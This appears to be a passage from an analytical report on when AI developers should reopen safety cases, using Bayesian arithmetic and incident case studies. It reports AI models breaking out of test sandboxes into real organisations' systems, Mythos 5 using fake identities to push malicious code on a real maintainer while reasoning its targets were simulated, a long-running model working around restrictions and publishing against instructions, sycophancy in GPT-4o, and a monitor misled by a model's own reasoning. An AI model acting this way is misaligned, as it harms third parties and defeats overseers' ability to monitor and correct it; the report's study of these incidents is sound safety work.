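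If the record restarts with each release, it stays short. In four months, the time between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, the coding agent would run about 3.5 million sessions. Seeing no events in those sessions would rule out only rates above roughly 0.9 per million.

The rule of three is pessimistic because it ignores what the company knew before it started counting. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be "candid than conservative" and to put available knowledge into a prior probability. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such limits. If the company multiplied an upper limit on break-ins by an upper limit on the share of break-ins that do damage, the result would be more cautious than the 5% level suggests. The company would do better to write down what it believes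 before release, including its doubts, and then update those beliefs.

### How one event changes the odds

The company is 95% sure that the rate of break-ins is 1 per 100 million sessions. It sees a 5% chance that the rate is 1 per million and that the tests missed this, perhaps because they never gave the agent a reason to break in. In the next million sessions, the monitors find at least one break-in.

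If the claim is right, the chance of that was about 1%. If the doubt is right, it was 63%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the higher rate is now

(0.05 × 0.632) / (0.05 × 0.632 + 0.95 × 0.00995) = 0.77.

The doubt has risen from 5% to 77%, or to 66% if the company knows there was exactly one break-in. A million quiet sessions would have lowered the doubt only from 5% to 1.9%.

The result depends heavily on how much doubt there was at the start:

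| Doubt before | Doubt after one or more break-ins in a million sessions |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 5% | 77% |
| 20% | 94% |

A company could protect its claim by declaring a very small doubt, but it would need evidence for that, and a clean record can't supply much. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from "the inevitability of uncertainty", since people can rarely assert a safety claim with certainty. Before the break-in, the expected rate, which is the average of the two rates weighted by their probabilities, was about 6 per 100 million. That was six times the number in the safety case, and the 5% doubt contributed more to it than the claim did. After the break-in, the expected rate is about 77 per 100 million.

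A weaker claim might be that the agent breaks into outsiders' computers once per million sessions, with a 5% chance that the true rate is twice that. The chance of at least one break-in in a million sessions is 63% at the claimed rate and 86% at the doubled rate. Observing a break-in therefore raises the probability of the doubled rate from 5% to 6.7%, which is not by itself a reason to reopen the safety case. The break-in is just as bad for its victim, and a rate of 1 per million may well be unacceptable, but the company had already disclosed that rate and the reviewers had accepted it.

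### Events that should count at first sight

There is no agreed list of events that should reopen a safety case by themselves. By the reasoning above, though, some events are so improbable under the original argument that waiting for another would be a mistake. For these, the company should reopen the affected premise as soon as it has confirmed what happened:

- A serious type of failure that is missing from the safety case. The company has no forecast to compare it with, and its list of possible harms has turned out to be incomplete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a separate claim that its "threat modeling is sufficient". A serious failure that nobody had listed would be evidence against a claim like that even if it did no damage.
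- A breach of something the case treats as impossible. If a premise is that the agent has no access to the internet, one connection refutes it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes Anthropic's conclusion in April 2026 that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". One confirmed example would be enough to falsify that sentence.
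- A near miss in which only luck prevented the harm.

Most of the claims in Anthropic's August report are softer, using terms such as "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "low". This is more honest than claiming impossibility, but it makes it hard to tell how a single event affects the argument. One event in a million sessions could undermine a claim of "very unlikely" if the phrase meant 1 in 100 million sessions, but not if it meant 1 in a million.

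How much a near miss should count depends on what stopped it. Suppose the company's safety case includes a permission check that blocked 90% of attempted break-ins in tests. A claimed rate of 1 successful break-in per 100 million sessions then implies about 10 attempts per 100 million. An attempt in the first million sessions had roughly a 10% chance if the claim is true and was almost certain if the doubt is correct, so the probability that the doubt is correct rises from 5% to 36%. That is serious, but less serious than an actual break-in, because the company expected some attempts and had a working barrier.

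If the attempt failed because a stranger happened to look at the right moment, the company should treat the near miss as if the harm had occurred, since its safety case did not include that stranger as a safeguard. This puts the doubt at 77%.

### Reacting to every anecdote

One objection to reopening a safety case over a single event is that a popular product generates reports of odd behavior every day. Some are false, some are jokes, and some describe rare events that the safety case predicted. A company that reopened its safety case after each report would never have a valid case.

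The coding agent runs about 10.4 million sessions a year. If its safety case has twenty "1 in 100 million" premises, and all of them are true, the company should expect about two confirmed events a year. Reopening one premise every six months seems manageable.

For a chatbot with a billion conversations a day, the same claim implies ten events a day for each premise. One more event is no evidence against the claim, and the company should put the daily count on a control chart. So the objection holds for very large products with claims of this strength. A single event is meaningful evidence against the claim only when the claimed rate multiplied by the number of sessions is well below one.

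False reports are a bigger nuisance. If the monitors wrongly report a break-in once every 10 million sessions, the first report raises the doubt about the premise from 5% to only 25%. Across twenty premises whose monitors err at the same rate, the company would get about 21 false reports a year. It should therefore confirm an event before reopening a premise, which may take someone an afternoon with the agent's logs. For some events, it should restrict the agent while it checks.

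The objection is harder to answer for failures that nobody listed, because almost any oddity can look like a new type of failure if someone describes it in enough detail. If an agent deletes a file and apologises in an unusual style, nobody may have foreseen the style, but the safety case doesn't depend on it. The company could decide in advance that an unlisted failure counts only if it could plausibly lead to the kind of harm that the case is about. People will still disagree about what is plausible, but that is a narrower disagreement.

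Looking for other cases also helps show how common an incident is, although only for the kinds of behaviour that the search can detect. After finding the four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned old transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It found no others as severe.

### Mythos 5 in the UK's cyber tests

The clearest recent example comes from a test rather than a product in use. *Incident Report* (2026) describes what happened when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times in total with seven models. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

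In 10 of the runs, an agent left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those 17 occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code tested it in isolation. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But it wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. By the reasoning above, this was a near miss that should count in full.

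Nine runs in 43 is 21%, and the usual 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 36%. That interval assumes the runs were independent, but one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used, so the rate is less certain than the interval suggests. AISI doesn't rely on the rate. It says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, but that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and that this alone deserves attention.

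This appears to have been a new type of failure. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic had never seen this kind of manipulation aimed at real people, either in earlier incidents or in its own evaluations. Anthropic did already know about recklessness more generally, having written before release that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

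AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not anticipate that they would use it against people. It had accepted that risk for earlier models and says it didn't revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. Recording the judgement as a premise with a validity condition, such as "reassess for each new generation of models", might have prompted AISI to revisit it sooner.

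*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities (2026)* attributes the episode to bad security, and quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as rejecting the idea that AI companies set their models up to fail. AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. However, AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly.

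The security explanation changes which premise of the safety case failed. The failed premise is about containment if the model was always likely to behave like this, and about the model if containment was reasonable for a well-behaved model. Here both premises seem to have failed, and the event is important under either explanation.

### Whether the model thought its targets were real

During the worst run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas" who were part of the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the event would be much weaker evidence that the model will harm real people. On 23 October 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of whether it did. Both replayed the run without internet access and changed the information available to the model.

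On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary of its work so far. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted Mythos 5 when it was about to submit the malicious code. They edited its summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When questioned separately, the model said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope after about four of these edits. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16.

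Anthropic's replays started from several points in the run. Bot Mutiny gives the results, which appear below with AISI's.

| Restarted from | What the researchers changed | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run (Anthropic) | Nothing | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Early in the run (Anthropic) | Its earlier reasoning now noted possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
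| Just before submitting the code (AISI) | 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was real | Continued in all 25 samples |
| Just before submitting the code (AISI) | The same, plus an instruction not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 |
| Middle or late in the attack (Anthropic) | Nothing | Stopped in 2% |
| Middle or late in the attack (Anthropic) | The transcript now showed that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

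The truth about the targets made a large difference in one of Anthropic's experiments and none in AISI's. Timing could explain this difference. Anthropic suggests that the model has a kind of "momentum", so that a warning works before an attack begins but rarely afterwards. But timing may not be the whole explanation, because Anthropic changed the model's own earlier reasoning, while AISI changed the facts in its summary.

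Järviniemi and colleagues call the model's behaviour "motivated reasoning" and list 15 invalid justifications. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. All the invalid justifications they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The model also became more likely to give that answer the longer it worked on the task, without new evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its work, but they had no information about the training and relied largely on what the model wrote about itself.

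If they are right, the belief that the targets were simulated is a poor reason to discount the event, since the belief partly resulted from the attack. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that it is in a simulation. Models also write this in real use. OpenAI found it in 0.76% of its employees' coding traffic. At that rate, the coding agent would write it in about 1,500 sessions a week, and in some of those sessions it might treat a customer's real database as simulated.

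### From the test to deployment

The 21% is weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would do this for ordinary users, because rates vary widely even between tests. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5, in 0.3%. Yet eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in a separate set of Anthropic's simulations, which used a different definition of harm, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

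The rule of three also applies to the lowest scores in AISI's simulations. Claude Opus 5.5 delivered no malicious code in 300 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 1%. Mythos 5.1's 0.3% rate comes from one run in 300 and has an upper limit of 1.6%, so the two models are hard to tell apart. The real uncertainty is larger because the 300 runs were 100 exercises repeated three times. GPT-5.5 delivered no malicious code in 500 runs, but the main reason it wrote down for stopping was practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where those obstacles are smaller.

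AISI and Anthropic both found that newer Claude models attacked much less. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI says it can't rule out that the models recognised the test. In AISI's simulations, the newer Claude models raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Recognising a test can make a model behave better, though it may behave worse if it thinks its targets are fake. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is especially hard to interpret because the model wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

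The fact that the model can do this without anyone telling it to does carry over, so a safety case for either Fable 5 or Mythos 5 could no longer rely on the model's own restraint. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, and Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's statement that those safeguards would have flagged the behaviour immediately. A safety case for Fable 5 could survive if it relied on them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Mythos 5 goes to invited organisations without the safeguard classifiers, so its safety case would have to rely on who the customers are, what they ask for and what they let the model access.

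A developer that wanted to keep a claim of 1 in 100 million for the deployed model would have to explain why a rate of 21% in the test doesn't contradict it. The gap is a factor of about 21 million. Perhaps only one session in 10,000 involves a difficult hacking task with open internet access, and perhaps the safeguards stop 99 attempts in 100. Then the deployed rate would be

0.21 × 0.0001 × 0.01,

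or about 21 per 100 million, which is still 21 times the claim. These figures are invented, but the exercise is useful because it turns "the test wasn't realistic" into two premises that the developer can check against its traffic.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributes this change from the company's earlier published conclusion to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic still released both models, which is some evidence that a company can respond to a handful of events without halting everything. But neither label has a number attached, so an outsider can't tell how much the incidents reduced the safety margin, or whether one more would change the rating to "moderate".

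## From first alarm to revised safety case

After a count crosses its control limit, or a single event casts doubt on a premise, the coding agent's company has to decide what to do next. A sensible order would be:

1. Confirm the observation by reading the transcripts and checking that the monitors work.
2. Restrict the agent if the harm could continue in the meantime.
3. Search past sessions for similar cases.
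4. Find the cause.
5. Revise the premise, repair the agent, or both.
6. Test again.
7. Restore normal use, preferably in stages.

The order can vary. A search for similar cases may reveal the cause, and sometimes the company has to restrict the agent before it has confirmed anything.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts a similar sequence from cybersecurity, and much of its advice is about what to do before anything goes wrong. It recommends that a developer decide who can order a restriction and what would trigger one, allow for restrictions in its contracts, and agree on fallback options with customers who can't do without the model. The restrictions it lists range from blocking particular users to a complete shutdown, and include limiting the number of requests, removing features and banning certain uses. All of them require the developer to control access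 to the model.

### How much evidence each step needs

Reading a week's transcripts takes little work and changes nothing for users, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. In the earlier cost example, the company read them whenever the count was 5 or more, but it began a full investigation only if the probability that the rate had doubled was above 20%.

The company can work out a bar for restriction in the same way. Suppose confirmation prompts would stop 80% of destructive actions but waste $5,000 of customers' time a week. Each destructive action does $1,250 of damage, which matches the earlier figure of $5,000 for four. At the forecast rate of 4 a week, the prompts prevent $4,000 of damage and aren't worth their cost. At a doubled rate they prevent $8,000. If q is the probability that the rate has doubled, the company should turn the prompts on when

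4,000 × (1 + q) > 5,000, or q > 25%.

After a week with 10 destructive actions and a quick reading that found nothing, the probability that the rate had doubled was 28%. The company should restrict the agent even though the rate probably hasn't changed. If the rate has doubled, the company would typically need three more weeks of data to be 95% sure. In those weeks the agent would take about 24 destructive actions, and the prompts would have stopped about 19 of them. The company can also remove the prompts at any time, but it can't recover data that had no backup.

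Withdrawing the agent requires stronger evidence, because it is far worse for customers and a milder measure may be enough. If the rate doubles to 8 a week, the prompts reduce it to 1.6, and the agent would stay within the limit of 8 until its rate without prompts passed 40. Good reasons to withdraw it would be a tenfold rise, signs that users approve the prompts without reading them, or an act so serious that the safety case does not allow it even once.

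Because the prompts hide the agent's unrestricted rate, the company should also count the deletions that the agent proposes and users refuse.

OpenAI has imposed restrictions on a model before confirming the suspected risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI could not rule this out, so it tightened security around the model while testing continued.

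### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a response that went through most of the steps. The general-purpose model involved could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave it to a limited group inside the company and monitored what it did.

The model turned out to be much more persistent than its predecessors. When a restriction blocked a task, earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user, but this one often looked for a way around the restriction. Sometimes each step looked acceptable, but the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access because its existing evaluations had not captured these failures.

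During the pause, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new evaluations. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect, and built a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

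The replay was a reasonable but narrow check of the repair. OpenAI notes that the model doesn't always repeat a misaligned action in the same situation, so the safeguards may not be the reason a replay is uneventful. A small set of replays also gives an imprecise estimate of how often the monitor misses failures. If a company replays 20 failures and its monitor catches all 20, the monitor could still miss up to 14% of similar failures (the upper 95% confidence limit). It might miss other kinds of failures far more often.

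OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on the new evaluations also made it safer in actual use. This is better evidence than the replay because it concerns new tasks, but OpenAI gives no figures.

The safeguards also interrupted users. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt them less. The replay results presumably came from the stricter version, so each adjustment makes them less relevant. The "practical drift" that Denney and Pai describe can begin this way, so it would make sense to rerun the replay after every round of tuning.

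Even a quick response can come too late to prevent some harms. In one case, the model published work outside the company after OpenAI had told it to share the results only internally. OpenAI soon withdrew the work, but other people had already seen and built on it.

### Anthropic's two searches

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how this incident led the company to go back through its own tests.

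It started on 23 July, and the same day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It immediately stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations, a day before it identified any break-in. By the end of the next day it had found three incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

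The three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one run in 23,500. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. If Anthropic had waited for complaints, it might not have found any of the incidents.

The search also missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing runs included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. Until then, the earliest known incident had dated from April.

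Because of this error of scope, Anthropic could not recognise the fourth incident without knowing that those runs belonged in the search. Planting test cases among the 141,006 runs, as the coding agent's company might do to check its monitors, would not have revealed that runs were missing, but an independent list of every run with a network connection might have.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These transcripts included many tests unrelated to hacking, as well as records from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Claude reviewed the 1.9% of transcripts that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

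The wider search is good evidence that such incidents were rare, but it could have missed some. It found all four known incidents, which is consistent with a detection rate as low as 47%. Claude also never reviewed the roughly 472 million transcripts that the initial scan did not flag. Human review on that scale is impractical, since spending even one minute on each of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would take one person about 77 working years.

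An AI reviewer can also be misled by the transcripts it reads. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. After the researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Claude did recognise this incident in the wider search, but it might have made the same mistake with other transcripts.

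The number of cases a search finds also depends on how serious a case must be to count. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published a month after the results of the wide search, describes a further group of cases that Anthropic considers much less severe. In some, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction on data. These cases would contradict a safety case's claim that "Claude respects access restrictions", though not necessarily a claim of "no severe break-ins".

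### A diagnosis that changed

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had wrongly told the models in its prompts that there was no internet access, so they could arguably have believed their targets were simulated. If that was right, isolating the tests better would fix most of the problem.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, examined the models' internal activity, and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also wrote that it should have relied less on Claude's stated beliefs.

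Reruns also weakened a July result that had seemed to suggest that newer models behave better. In a single run, Anthropic's newest model at the time had stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. When the researchers restarted the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again in only about 5.5% of reruns, so the original run was very weak evidence of how the model usually behaves.

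The early diagnosis did no obvious harm, because Anthropic kept investigating and had already stopped the tests. But if Anthropic had ended its investigation in July, it would have fixed the isolation but not the models' behaviour. A company that needs to say something quickly can publish its first diagnosis, but it shouldn't restore full use based on that diagnosis.

Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it now regrets one decision. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one was trained on tasks in which the right response to a legitimate obstacle was to give up. The other version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. Leaving out those tasks probably contributed to the misbehaviour, so this looks like a missed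 change, in which a real deviation was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Restoring use in stages

Anthropic did not lift its restrictions all at once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, gives a different status for each activity:

| What Anthropic paused | What it changed | Status at the end of August |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cybersecurity tests | A monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person; stronger isolation for the riskiest tests | Running |
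| Outside partners' tests of unreleased models | Rules on isolation, monitoring and stating what is off limits | Running |
| Riskier reinforcement learning | A similar monitor | Mostly running, but some parts still waiting for manual review or a better monitor |

Under their rules, the partners should also check that each exercise has a solution, because a model that can't finish a task legitimately is more likely to look for another way.

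People who clear a system for use again can make mistakes too. In April, before the incidents came to light, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as rewarding a model for cheating, and required each repaired task to pass a new review. But it found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. The coding agent's company could have a second person check a sample of the alarms the first reviewer dismissed.

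### Rolling back GPT-4o

A developer that has kept the previous version of a model can withdraw the new one without cutting off its users. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after it made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

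OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

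OpenAI rolled back the update before it knew the cause. Days later, its assessment was still an early one: several changes that had each looked beneficial had together encouraged sycophancy. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Testing each change separately would not have revealed their combined effect, as with the coding agent's rate of destructive actions and its share of failed restores.

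Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. The tests OpenAI used to approve releases did not include one for sycophancy, and it decided to release the model. It later called this the wrong decision, added tests for sycophancy, and committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when the measurements look good.

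A rollback restores a version that already has a record in real use, but that record helps only if the new version introduced the fault. If the coding agent's count rose because customers brought riskier tasks, the old version would face the same tasks and might do no better. A rollback also doesn't help people the new version has already harmed.

### What should close a reopened case

Suppose the company traces the coding agent's extra deletions to a faulty way of cleaning up temporary files. It builds 50 tests from the observed failures and repairs the agent, which then passes all 50. The company now has good evidence that it has fixed this fault. But its original tests missed the fault, which is why it forecast only 2 destructive actions per 100,000 sessions, and the same testing method could miss others. So the premise that the tests predict real behaviour is still in doubt.

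No published standard specifies when to close a reopened case, so the conditions suggested here come from the earlier reasoning. The identified cause should account for most of the deviation, and a replay should show that the repair removes the deviation. The agent should also pass tests that the people who repaired it haven't seen. One way to arrange this is to give them tests built from half of the observed failures and hold back the other half for the final check.

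Anthropic's new tests show why one kind of test isn't enough. In simulated coding work that a model couldn't finish without probing the boundary of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. But Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of the simulated hacking runs mentioned earlier, which had no legitimate solution. A company that had used only the coding tests might have considered the problem solved.

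The company should then make a new forecast and check it against limited use before restoring full use. This check can be slow. The earlier test for showing the agent was below its limit allowed at most 9 destructive actions in 400,000 sessions, or two weeks of full traffic. Collecting that many sessions would take 20 weeks at a tenth of the traffic, longer than OpenAI took to go from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6. At half the traffic it would take four weeks, but a failed repair would affect more users.

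One good forecast isn't enough to restore confidence in the method. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the method's forecasts are right within a factor of two, the company would need 29 correct forecasts in a row, since 0.9 to the 29th power is just under 0.05. Twenty indicators would supply 40 forecasts over two releases, but forecasts based on the same tests tend to share those tests' flaws, so the company would need more than 29. Until it has a better record, it should assume larger forecasting errors and keep a wider margin.

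If the company can't wait that long, it can change the argument to depend less on the forecast. OpenAI seems to have done this with its long-running model. It accepts that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and also relies on limited access, monitors that can intervene, and its ability to pause the model again. This argument is reasonable, but its main premise is now that the monitors catch serious misbehaviour in time. To support that premise, the company would need to measure how often they do, including for failures other than those that prompted the monitors.

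Whichever argument it chooses, the company should write down the conditions for closing the reopened safety case before it starts the repair. Once the agent is passing its new tests and customers are asking for it back, the company will be tempted to decide that passing those tests is enough.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes these episodes as reopening a safety case, and their accounts leave out most of what a reader would need to judge the decisions that way. OpenAI doesn't say how many times it saw the long-running model fail, in how many sessions, how long the pause lasted, or what share of bad actions the safeguards caught before and after the changes. For GPT-4o, it doesn't say how often replies were sycophantic or what level of sycophancy would have triggered a rollback.

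Anthropic publishes far more numbers, including the size of its searches and the results of many reruns. But it doesn't estimate how many incidents the searches could have missed, or give a threshold an activity had to meet before it resumed. In the spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work under "strict exit criteria", which it doesn't list. It says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of known alignment failures can be, but it gives no probability of serious harm before or after them.

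## Who decides, and what current rules require

In those episodes, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop and when to resume. Some written rules now affect such decisions, and the most detailed are in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The code's safety rules, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cover "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. These rules probably wouldn't cover an agent that wipes a few users' files, but they come closer than other current rules to setting a trigger for reopening a safety case.

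### The triggers now written down

Under Measure 7.2 of the code, a developer must explain in a report to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions in which that justification "would no longer hold". These are validity conditions under another name. Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The code gives five examples of such grounds:

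- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially.
- People use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the tests or the risk assessment were materially wrong.

An incident with one company's model can oblige another company to review a similar model. An update includes a full new risk assessment. If the risks are unacceptable, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

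The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July governs the company's public reports on catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises how OpenAI meets the EU code, and also serves as the framework it must publish under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Google DeepMind's framework contains the clause on post-market monitoring quoted earlier.

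| Rule | What triggers action | Who judges | Deadline | Rate of behaviour given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Grounds to think the justification "materially undermined" | The developer | A "reasonable" time; before release if the developer is changing the model; every six months for its most capable models | None |
| Anthropic's policy | A released model significantly more capable, or an internal one significantly riskier, than those already analysed | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | On release, or 30 days after the determination for an internal model; regular reports every three to six months | None |
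| OpenAI's framework | The same "materially undermined" test | OpenAI, with oversight by the board of its Irish company | No date for the update; a check every six months | None |
| Google DeepMind's clause | Whatever monitoring makes "necessary" | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident, or a new or substantially modified model | The developer, which reports incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for an incident, 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger; a report on a new model by its release | None |

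SB 53 also requires large developers to publish criteria for updating their frameworks, but lets them choose the criteria. Some frameworks include numbers. OpenAI's, for example, counts a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. That defines the harm to avoid, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether 9 destructive actions in a week are too many.

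Anthropic's triggers for extra reports concern new models, so they would not cover a change in an existing one. Suppose a model that Anthropic had already analysed began to delete files at ten times the expected rate. Under the policy, Anthropic could wait for its next regular report, up to six months later, though it would still have to consider the EU trigger. In practice, Anthropic published its account of the July break-ins within about a week of finding them, although the policy didn't require it to act that quickly.

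OpenAI's version of the EU trigger is slightly weaker than the original. Under the code, a developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed" (affordances are roughly what the model has access to). OpenAI's framework allows the company to skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, and doesn't mention propensities. A coding agent that has become more reckless but not more capable would qualify for OpenAI's exception but not for the code's. The framework is a public summary, so the full document may follow the code more closely.

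How strict a deadline is also depends on the event that triggers it. An airline has 96 hours from an engine shutdown, an event that is hard to dispute. Anthropic's 30-day period begins when the company itself determines that an internal model is significantly riskier, so a company could take three months to reach that determination and still meet the deadline.

A developer can put numbers into the EU report. The coding agent's company could list "more than 4 destructive actions per 100,000 sessions" as a condition under Measure 7.2, and crossing that limit would then be grounds for an update. The code also requires a safety margin that accounts for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A record of past forecasting errors, like the one OpenAI has begun to build, is a natural way to set that margin.

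### Who pays for a missed change

Under all of these rules, the developer is the first to judge whether the trigger has occurred, and its judgement is usually final. The developer also pays for reopening the case, while users and third parties bear much of the harm if it isn't reopened.

In the earlier cost model, with investigations at $10,000 and a doubled rate causing $5,000 of extra damage a week, the cheapest trigger was 9 destructive actions. That model assumed the company paid for all the damage. If it pays for only a fifth, the company's cheapest trigger rises to 11.

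If the company pays for a tenth of the damage, its cheapest policy is never to investigate. A repaired agent runs for 19 weeks on average before its rate doubles again, so a repair saves the company $9,500 (19 × $500), which is less than the investigation costs. Users would then suffer $5,000 of extra damage every week indefinitely. With the trigger at 9, the damage and the investigations together averaged $1,230 a week.

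Reopening the case makes the incentive worse. Suppose each confirmed change also costs the company $50,000 in lost sales. The company now gains from investigating only if it bears more than

(10,000 + 50,000) / (19 × 5,000),

or 63%, of the damage. Real developers do bear some of the harm through lawsuits and lost customers. Those pressures depend on outsiders finding out, though, and a company that doesn't investigate has less to disclose.

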